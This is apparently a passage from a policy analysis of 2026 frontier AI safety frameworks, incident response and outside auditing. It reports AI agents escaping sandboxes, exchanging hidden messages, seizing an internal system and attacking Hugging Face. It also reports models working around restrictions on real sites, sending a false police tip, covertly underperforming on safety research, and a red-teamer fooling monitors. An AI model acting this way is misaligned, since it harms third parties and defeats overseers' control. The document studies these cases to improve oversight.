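The law did not prevent this. Gallagher reports that Anthropic met the requirements of SB 53 with a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it released shortly before the law came into force. The framework sorts risks into levels but attaches no binding safeguards to them. It became enforceable, while Anthropic's more detailed policy stayed voluntary. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on this issue, but the case supports the earlier worry that such laws encourage vague frameworks.

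Google DeepMind has both strengthened and weakened its framework. In February 2025 the company wrote that it might not adopt its own safety measures unless others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025, but kept a narrower provision about weakening security when other public models are as capable and less secure. By July 2026 it had extended the framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. According to one of the index's experts, it had also in effect cancelled its earlier commitments to pause. It is still unclear who inside Google DeepMind could stop a release if the executives wanted it.

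OpenAI added the competitor clause to its safety framework in April 2025. In August 2026 it announced that it was revising the framework again (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). There was good reason to revise it, since that summer's events had shown that a model could do damage long before release. But the timing is awkward, because OpenAI began the rewrite in the same month that it first said one of its models might have reached the framework's highest danger level.

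A company can revise its safety rules without breaking a promise, and in a field this new, a company that never revised them would be more worrying. But outsiders often can't tell whether a revision improves the rules or weakens them. Stelling and colleagues recommend that companies publish a list of changes with a reason for each. A company with good reasons for its changes could do this with little effort.

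### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity, the level below "Critical". OpenAI was not certain that the model was that capable, but chose this level as a precaution because the model had passed all three of the company's hacking tests.

The Midas Project argued that, under OpenAI's framework, this decision also required safeguards against misalignment during internal use, in case the model deceived staff or sabotaged their work. The group said that OpenAI had released the model without them and so had broken SB 53, which makes large developers follow their own frameworks. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The company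 argued that the extra safeguards applied only to a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests had not found this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, and its internal experts agreed.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with the model, contains evidence on both sides of this question. OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that the safeguards applied regardless of autonomy. It also admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had to rely on substitutes. It acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use, which checked activity only afterwards, would not have been adequate for the formal safeguards report.

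The system card also mentions that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on hard hacking tasks after tens of hours. This fits poorly with the claim that the model couldn't work alone for long, though the testers may have given it a lot of help.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, read the same documents and found nothing ambiguous in them. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the possible breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies. The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

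OpenAI may well be right about what it meant to write, but it could have corrected the wording before the release, when nobody would have suspected a motive. It announced the narrower meaning only on the day the broader one would have interfered with a product. Even if the clarification was honest, outsiders can't rely on a promise when the company decides afterwards what it meant. No independent body could have settled the question before the model came out.

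Gallagher describes two further cases. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new safety evaluations after any "material increase in performance", but it first pointed to the older model's evaluations, and later said it had run others that it had not published. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on that model.

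xAI had promised not to release any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. This is the clearest breach of the three, partly because xAI had given a number. A company with vaguer rules could have released the same model without breaking any of them.

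The Midas Project looks for violations, so its cases can't show how often developers keep their promises. In a common pattern among these cases, the company interprets its rule more narrowly than readers had, just before or after a release.

### When OpenAI stopped

OpenAI had also made a promise that would be very expensive to keep. If a model reached the Critical level, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards adequate for that level. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, several experts said the models involved seemed to have already reached that level. Johnston agreed but conceded that the definition left room for argument, because it refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and nobody outside knew how severe the flaws in this case were. OpenAI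 did not answer the question directly and said it was reviewing the incident.

OpenAI did stop some of its work after the attack. It immediately shut off its frontier models in research systems where they could run code or use tools that reached the internet, then restored each use as it became safer. On August 7 the company said it could not rule out that another unreleased model, Astra, was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On August 18 its largest planned training run was still on hold, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

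This was a real sacrifice for OpenAI, which reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its researchers could not resume much of their work with Astra until they had moved it to more secure systems, and the new monitoring added a lasting expense.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how strictly one reads it. Development did not completely halt, because smaller experiments continued, as did some training of Astra that met the new rules. But the framework required a halt only until OpenAI had specified suitable standards, which it was doing during those weeks. That requirement is much less demanding than a promise to halt until development is safe.

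The interruption was short, and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first announcement. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations would get access first, paying customers would follow "in the coming days", and only a small group of trusted testers would get the model's strongest hacking abilities. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the phased rollout with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos.

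OpenAI held back the models that attacked Hugging Face only after the harm was done, but it held back Astra, which the company says took no part in the attack, before any known harm. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", which is hard to accept in full. Before the attack, the company had not monitored all the training runs in which models used tools, and it made such monitoring compulsory for its most capable models only afterwards. A pause is also easier to defend to investors when customers and officials have just seen what can go wrong.

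### A model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for the first camp. On September 28, 2026, the company said it would hold the model back because of its own researchers' concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent, but also more likely to do things nobody had authorised. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it was also more prone to deception than earlier models, and that OpenAI had planned to release it in October.

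In this case, the tests found a problem and the company gave up the model's public release, although no law required it to. The first camp says a well-run developer will do this.

Two facts make the case somewhat weaker. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so it still had a new model to sell, and missing one update probably cost it much less than missing a whole generation would have. OpenAI also kept GPT-6.1 Astra from customers before it could harm them, but only after other agents had already misbehaved outside the company. The week before the decision, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by getting into government websites without permission.

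Jackson credits OpenAI for holding back the model but still finds the episode worrying, because a private company was free to release it. The concern is fair even though the decision was good. A company with less money, or with a rival about to launch, could have seen the same test results and released the model.

### Other sacrifices

OpenAI's delayed stock market listing is much weaker evidence, because the company also had ample commercial reasons to wait. Altman said in September that OpenAI would put off the listing until it could make safety decisions with confidence. The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* reported that he was holding out for that valuation, while advisers worried about unstable markets and the poor performance of SpaceX's shares. OpenAI was also making heavy losses, and the number of people using ChatGPT had stopped growing. In a message to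 staff described by The Decoder, Altman said that rapid progress in AI might make it better to stay private for a while, but that the need for money to buy computing power could speed up a listing.

Safety may have been one reason for OpenAI's delay, but if the company would have waited anyway, it gave up nothing for safety. The delay did not prevent any particular harm, though it may have spared the company some pressure from shareholders.

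Anthropic made a more definite sacrifice when it refused to let the Pentagon use its model without restrictions. It refused pre-emptively, out of concern about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract, according to the Future of Life Institute. But a company can give up a contract to keep a promise and still be unable to confirm that its customers are respecting its limits. When journalists asked Amodei about a strike in Iran that had reportedly killed around 120 children, he did not know how the military had used Anthropic's system.

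The Chinese developer Moonshot also gave up some of its model's hacking skill to limit misuse. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on October 23, 2026.

Moonshot took this precaution before publishing the model's weights on November 4. The timing mattered more than usual because publication let anyone download the model and run it on their own computers. OpenAI can withdraw a model or add a monitor when something goes wrong, but Moonshot could do neither after publishing the weights. People with enough skill and computing power could also try to train the missing knowledge back in.

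## Whether danger is noticed inside a developer and acted on in time

A developer can keep a promise to stop only if somebody notices the danger and tells a person who can order the stop. OpenAI paused much of its work in the summer of 2026, but only after its models had attacked Hugging Face. Its staff had seen parts of the problem about six weeks earlier and had at least three chances to prevent the attack.

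### Who knew what at OpenAI

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Agents running on these models found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, although in many of their tasks OpenAI allowed neither. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to May 12 and the first forbidden internet access to May 26.

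Around that time an internal team saw some of the internet access and an agent using the messages, but the agents carried on through June. OpenAI has not said publicly which team this was, whom it told or what anyone decided.

On June 27 a security tool raised an alert during ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability that OpenAI ran with some safeguards switched off to measure what its models could do. Responders traced the alert to agents that were exchanging messages and probing the internal network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary, according to OpenAI's technical report.

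A week later the agents' activity overloaded an internal system and it went down. On July 5 staff opened a security incident and found that agents had taken administrator-level control of that system. Staff took the system offline, revoked the agents' access, blocked the weakness they knew about and rebuilt the system. OpenAI later admitted that the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the messages or understand their significance, although responders had found them eight days earlier. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet.

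Between July 11 and 13 the agents broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19 another alert, about unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems, led staff to stop the test. On July 20 OpenAI staff exchanged information with Hugging Face and realised that the attacker was probably OpenAI's own models. OpenAI made this public a day later.

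By July 23, after the decision to stop, staff believed they had shut down all work with that family of models, but they later found another copy in use and stopped it on July 29.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to investigate only the events of July 7 to 13 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Their investigation therefore left out the decisions of May, June and July 5, which the public knows about only from OpenAI's short account.

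### Why the test went on

The people who saw the early signs were apparently not the people who led the response in July. Suppose staff initially see a 1% chance that the agents are seriously out of control, and each of three signs (the sighting in May, the alert in June and the takeover in July) is five times as likely if they are as if they are not. If the signs are independent, someone who knows of one should raise that estimate to about 4.8%, and someone who knows of all three should raise it to about 56%. Three teams that each know of only one sign could therefore reasonably carry on, although someone who knew of all three would have stopped.

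This excuses the team in May more than the leaders in July. By July 5 staff knew that agents had taken over an internal system, which is much stronger evidence than in the example. They seem to have responded as they would to an ordinary break-in, by repairing the damage and closing the hole. But the intruder was a model that OpenAI was still testing, and the repairs did not change the model.

OpenAI found afterwards that complex cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind this model. Training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). The test results also contained a clue. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the attack. A security engineer repairing a server had little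 reason to look at this evidence, and an alignment researcher might not have heard about the server.

*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, cites five people who said that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. But being able to look up information is different from being responsible for putting the signs of danger together. OpenAI has since restricted access to sensitive work. It has good reason to worry about spies, since federal agents charged one of its engineers in October with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. But the restrictions may also mean that fewer people outside a team can notice when something is wrong.

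Deadlines made it harder to act on the problems people did notice. Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no new protections followed. The New York Times, which saw the messages, reported this in September, and the account also appears in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

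The warning was accurate. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The company used them on many training runs and most of its staff's coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the attack.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, told MIT Technology Review that the hacks were accidents during tests of experimental models. He said they came from a single cluster of activity in May and June, under flawed procedures that OpenAI had since dropped (interview summarised in *Media Monitor*, 2026). When Reuters asked about the wider complaints over security, a spokesperson said that OpenAI invests heavily in protection and that its recent actions showed the programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". Neither statement explains why the executives turned the two employees down.

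Similar complaints go back at least two years. In 2024 The Decoder relayed a Washington Post report that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a launch date, and had invited staff to the launch party before testing began. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch was stressful. That September a former employee, Saunders (2024), told the US Senate that the company had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" when competition is so tense. Most of these critics had left or would not give their names, but they describe the same pressure to move quickly at different times.

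Still, a launch date can't fully explain the decision to continue on June 27, because OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage. It is also unclear whether the on-call staff could have stopped the test on their own authority. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", which suggests the old rules were ambiguous.

The default matters a lot when the evidence is weak. If pausing a test costs $100,000 and letting a real breakout continue causes $20 million of damage, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a breakout is above 0.5%. But if $18 million of that damage falls on other companies, a team that counts only its own employer's losses would continue until the chance reached 5%. In the earlier example, someone on such a team who knew of only one sign would have put the chance at 4.8%, below the team's threshold,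 and let the test continue.

### When nobody notices

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs and carried on. On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said its models had also broken into real systems during hacking tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In several of Anthropic's cases, nobody seems to have noticed anything wrong until well afterwards.

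Anthropic later counted four cases, all in tests built by a contractor called Irregular. The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Meta blamed Irregular for mistakenly giving a Meta model internet access, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Irregular said it had fixed the problem and was developing new standards for testing models safely.

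Anthropic considers its cases narrower than OpenAI's. Each involved a single agent that kept to the exercise and did not hide what it had done, and in some cases the agent tried to stop. But the false instructions do not fully excuse this behaviour. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked those systems.

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

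One of those actions was a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, which the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026). Clear rules about who can stop a test would not have helped here, because nobody knew the test needed stopping.

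Some problems are hard to notice even when staff read the model's work. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it give up on solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research and 16% when they were described as research to make models more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

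OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. A monitor can check for attempts to break into a server, but work that is slightly worse than it could have been looks much like an honest failure. A tester would need roughly 500 independent items under each description to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 16% to 10% at the usual standard of statistical significance. A supervisor who reads a dozen results has almost no chance of noticing such a drop.

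The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI conceded that openly refusing many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The problem matters more as developers give models a larger share of safety research, because safeguards the models help build could be weaker than their designers think.

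### New rules for stopping

OpenAI's most useful change is probably to make pausing the default. The most severe monitor alerts now page safety, security and research staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, by contrast, the test continued because responders saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

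OpenAI is writing down which signs staff must escalate, which teams must respond and who decides on a pause or a restart. This should make it less likely that security staff handle a breakout without hearing from the people who study the model's behaviour. An internal group of safety leaders and a board committee reviewed the changes. In August a senior executive also moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to a Reuters source. Chen said that OpenAI had shifted between 5% and 10% of its computing power from training to safety work.

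OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring methods using what it had learned from the incident, and a future breakout may look different. An extra day's warning would not have been enough by itself, since staff had two weeks' warning from the June alert. OpenAI's fast shutdown system also helps only if somebody gives the order.

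In late September OpenAI reported that agents had again reached the public internet without permission, the first such case since it took preventive measures. It also began reviewing records of agents' activity going back to January.

Anthropic relied more on preventing dangerous actions. Besides using the classifier that blocks escape attempts, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after the October findings. The suspension will make some tests less realistic, but it doesn't depend on a tired employee interpreting an alert correctly.

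Anthropic also searched the records of its recent internal tests for earlier escapes. In tests run inside its own sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside systems. It did find several faulty set-ups that models had exploited, but none led to a breach elsewhere. A company that looked only for actual damage would not have found these near misses.

### The cases that stay private

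These incidents can't show how often developers notice danger in time, because a developer that catches a problem early has little reason to announce it. Suppose one company has 200 dangerous episodes in a year and stops 95% of them, while another has 20 and stops half. Each has ten failures, so if only failures become public, they look the same, even though the first is much better at catching problems and the second has far fewer to catch.

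Developers do publish some successes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one, and was published on July 20, the day the company linked its models to the Hugging Face attack. While a few employees were trying out a model built for long tasks, OpenAI noticed failures that its earlier tests had missed. It paused access, created new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access. The ignored warnings occurred at OpenAI in the same period, so its procedures evidently worked better in some parts of the company than in others.

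Published accounts are also biased in the other direction, because they leave out incidents that nobody has found. thezvi pointed out that the models in OpenAI's account had mostly escaped to report that they had finished their tasks, which made the escapes easy to notice. A model that left its sandbox for another reason and didn't announce it might never appear in such an account.

The number of incidents a company discloses also depends on how hard it looks for them. Anthropic found its four cases by searching 481 million transcripts. A rival that searched a thousandth as many could easily have found none and looked safer. Comparing companies by their disclosed incidents would therefore put the ones that search carefully and publish what they find at a disadvantage.

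### How outsiders can help warnings travel

An employee whose managers ignore a warning needs somewhere else to take it and protection against losing their job. In 2024 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for both. They wanted an anonymous way to reach the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also objected to agreements that stopped departing staff from criticising their former employer. OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign such agreements, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. It stopped that year after the practice became public.

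California's SB 53 grants part of what they asked for by protecting employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53, or use a contract to stop them from reporting it. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

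Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and pass reports to officers and directors at least every quarter. In Europe, employees can report breaches of the AI Act through an encrypted channel that the European Commission's AI Office opened in November 2025.

This probably wouldn't have changed much at OpenAI. The two employees who complained about monitoring had already reached top executives, and whistleblower law protects the person who gives a warning but doesn't require anyone to act on it. A report to the directors might have led to the warning being reconsidered, but a quarterly report could have come too late, since only two weeks separated the June alert from the attack. The employees might also have struggled to show that poor monitoring was a catastrophic risk, which the law defines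 as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team around the start of October, which shows another gap. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Korbak says OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing him was how he communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Talking to METR was my job." The third, Jasmine Wang, says the company accused her of looking at an executive's email, which it had given her access to for recruiting.

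OpenAI says all three broke its rules on handling information, and it did not connect the dismissals to METR or the incident. Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, particularly when spies are trying to steal those secrets. But the three wrote that colleagues had become "afraid to speak", and that could happen even if the dismissals were fair. If Korbak's account is correct, SB 53 may not help him, because its list of people employees can safely report to does not include private evaluators. Legislators could add evaluators the company has invited in to that list.

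Incident reporting depends less on an employee's courage, because the company has the duty to report. But SB 53's 15-day deadline covers only critical safety incidents, which the law defines narrowly. Most categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The attack might qualify, but lawyers could dispute that at length. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries help only if the developer has recognised the risk.

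European law has a different gap. Its duty to report serious incidents applies only once a model is on the market, and OpenAI never sold the model that did most of the damage, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out. OpenAI did sell GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, so the duty may cover some of what happened.

A broader rule, requiring developers to report any unauthorised internet access within 15 days, would have made OpenAI's report on the events of May 26 due by June 10, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. An official who later received the June alert could have connected it to the earlier report, which nobody at OpenAI seems to have done in time. Reports could also help other developers. If one company had discovered and reported Irregular's mistake, an agency could have told the contractor's other customers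 to check their tests.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wants the law to go further and require companies to publish records of what engineers asked their agents to do and what the agents did. "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret," Delangue said after the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Public records would let many more people study what went wrong, but attackers could also learn new methods from them. A confidential report to an agency, with a public summary once the affected companies have repaired their systems, would avoid most of that danger.

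Outsiders currently have to apply pressure mostly after the damage is done. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI promised a technical report in July, when other AI executives were demanding details. OpenAI published it a month later. Alabama's attorney general has sent the company a subpoena, and 15 states have told it to preserve its documents. Investigators could eventually learn who decided to continue the test on June 27 and what they knew, but too late to warn the next victim.

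A broad duty to report also has drawbacks. An agency could miss an important report among thousands of trivial ones, so it would need staff who can tell them apart. Companies that must report whatever they find also have a reason not to look. The Australian government said OpenAI took 84 days to tell it about a breach of the national health-care system. A deadline that starts at discovery doesn't limit how long a breach goes unnoticed, so a reporting law needs to require monitoring too. The law could encourage honesty by treating near misses much more leniently when companies report them promptly than when they conceal them.

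## Whether outside testers and auditors can see enough to matter

A duty to report incidents covers only the dangers a developer has noticed. Outsiders who examine the models and records directly may find others, and they can tell the public whether a company's reassurances are true. In 2026 several developers gave outsiders more access than before, but on terms that limited what they could find out or change.

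### What an outsider needs

A tester who has only the public product can learn what it does for customers, but not what a stronger, unreleased model does inside the company. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR said after the attack on Hugging Face that investigators trying to explain such an incident should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally the developer would also retrain a model without some of that data, to see whether the behaviour disappears.

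An auditor's chance of finding a problem depends on how many records they read and who picks them. Suppose one record in 1,000 shows something alarming. An auditor who reads 100 at random has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one such record, and would have to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance. If the company picks the records, the auditor may see none of the alarming ones, however many they read.

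All this takes time, and METR thinks a full investigation could last weeks or months. It also takes expertise, which is mostly found among people who work or used to work for developers. METR's staff now include Joe Benton, who left Anthropic in September. Knowing how to test a model is also different from knowing how to audit a company, as Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out. Even good auditors may fall behind, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

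An outside auditor should also not depend on the developer's money, since experiments in other industries suggest that it matters who pays an auditor. METR relies mainly on donations and takes no funding from AI companies, though they give it substantial free use of their models. In August 2026 it announced that it had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can operate without fees. But it still needs a company's permission to get access, and a company that dislikes what METR publishes can choose not to invite it back.

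Finally, outside testers and auditors must be free to publish their findings, and someone must have a duty to act on them, because otherwise they can correctly identify a danger without anything being done about it.

Developers do have a good reason to limit access, since each outsider who has it gives thieves another target. METR's *Updates* (2026) mentions that attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A thief who got an auditor's access to an unreleased model could do much more damage.

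### METR's Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which examines the danger from AI agents inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used and monitored them. METR wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR assessed what the agents could do, whether they would try to do harm, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

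METR measured the agents' ability with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including an attempt to hack METR's own systems. Where progress was easy to check, agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at tasks that required stealth, strategic judgement or anticipating an opponent.

To judge whether agents would try to do harm, METR collected real incidents and studied what the companies' training rewarded. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power.

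As part of the study, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the safeguards by playing a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's planning notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. The models of the time had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, so METR concluded that they would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors as the researcher had.

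That conclusion relied partly on information METR could not get from testing, such as details of how the companies had built their models, and on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained the models' reasoning to look legible. Earlier, when METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it had to assume that many of the company's answers were in good faith, and it warned that its methods would not stop a developer determined to game the review.

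METR found that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

METR published this warning on May 19, a week after OpenAI's agents exchanged their first forbidden messages and a week before they first reached the internet without permission. OpenAI had taken part in the study, yet seven weeks later it was still running hacking tests without the monitors that read a model's reasoning. METR saw the general danger in time, but it could not make OpenAI switch those monitors on.

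### The 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists the cases behind the study, and METR adds new ones as it finds them. The list has 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR grades each for deception and for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. Twenty-five cases had elements of both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 if the companies had applied it.

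The number of incidents is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave. METR took 18 incidents from its own tests, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 cases of cheating after a quick review. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. The four companies privately contributed only two, both anonymously. Anthropic's models dominate the list partly because Anthropic publishes more. METR also used Claude Opus 4.7 to rank incidents within each level of severity, although seven of the incidents involved that model.

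Although METR had deep access, more than half of the list came from public documents. Access mattered more for the tests on internal models and for the work inside Anthropic. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

The companies also had some control over what the public learned. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR published. This is probably why they agreed to share so much. But it also means a company can learn about its own weaknesses while customers and lawmakers see mostly general conclusions about the industry. Readers can't tell which company supplied the two anonymous incidents, so the public can't press that company to improve.

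The study also covered only companies that volunteered. If most of the danger comes from the least careful developer, as the weakest-project arithmetic suggests, a voluntary study may miss it. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* argues that Congress should make outside evaluation mandatory. The group campaigns for this requirement, but the limited participation in METR's study supports its case.

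### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much a study's terms can narrow it, even when the investigators are independent and skilled. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the raw chain of thought, and let them talk to staff.

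The investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, lists what it left out: whether the safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were any good. A regulator or customer would probably ask those questions first. OpenAI answered some of them in its own report, which the investigators did not see before publication and had no mandate to check.

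The investigation also covered a narrow period. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives the dates as June 26 to July 13, with most of the work on the final week of that period. The investigation did not cover the agents' continued access to OpenAI's systems after July 13.

Three investigators working eight hours a day for six days would have 144 hours, or under seven minutes for each transcript. They therefore relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, using roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models, which the company paid for. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of this work, although it had played a small part in the attack. Auditors would not normally rely on a party connected to an incident to summarise the evidence. In one case an AI reader failed to make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent description, though the investigators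 found no sign that this was deliberate.

They also couldn't run the model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Deactivating and encrypting it was a reasonable safety precaution, but it ruled out the experiments METR had recommended a month earlier, such as slightly changing the model's situation to see what else it would do.

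OpenAI could redact the investigators' report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (beSpacific, 2026) reproduces the investigators' statement that, apart from the redactions they marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. This is much better than letting a company edit in secret. Critics still objected to calling the work independent, because OpenAI chose the questions and could refuse access next time. Some compared it unfavourably with US plane crash investigations, where a federal agency decides what to examine and the airline can't set the terms.

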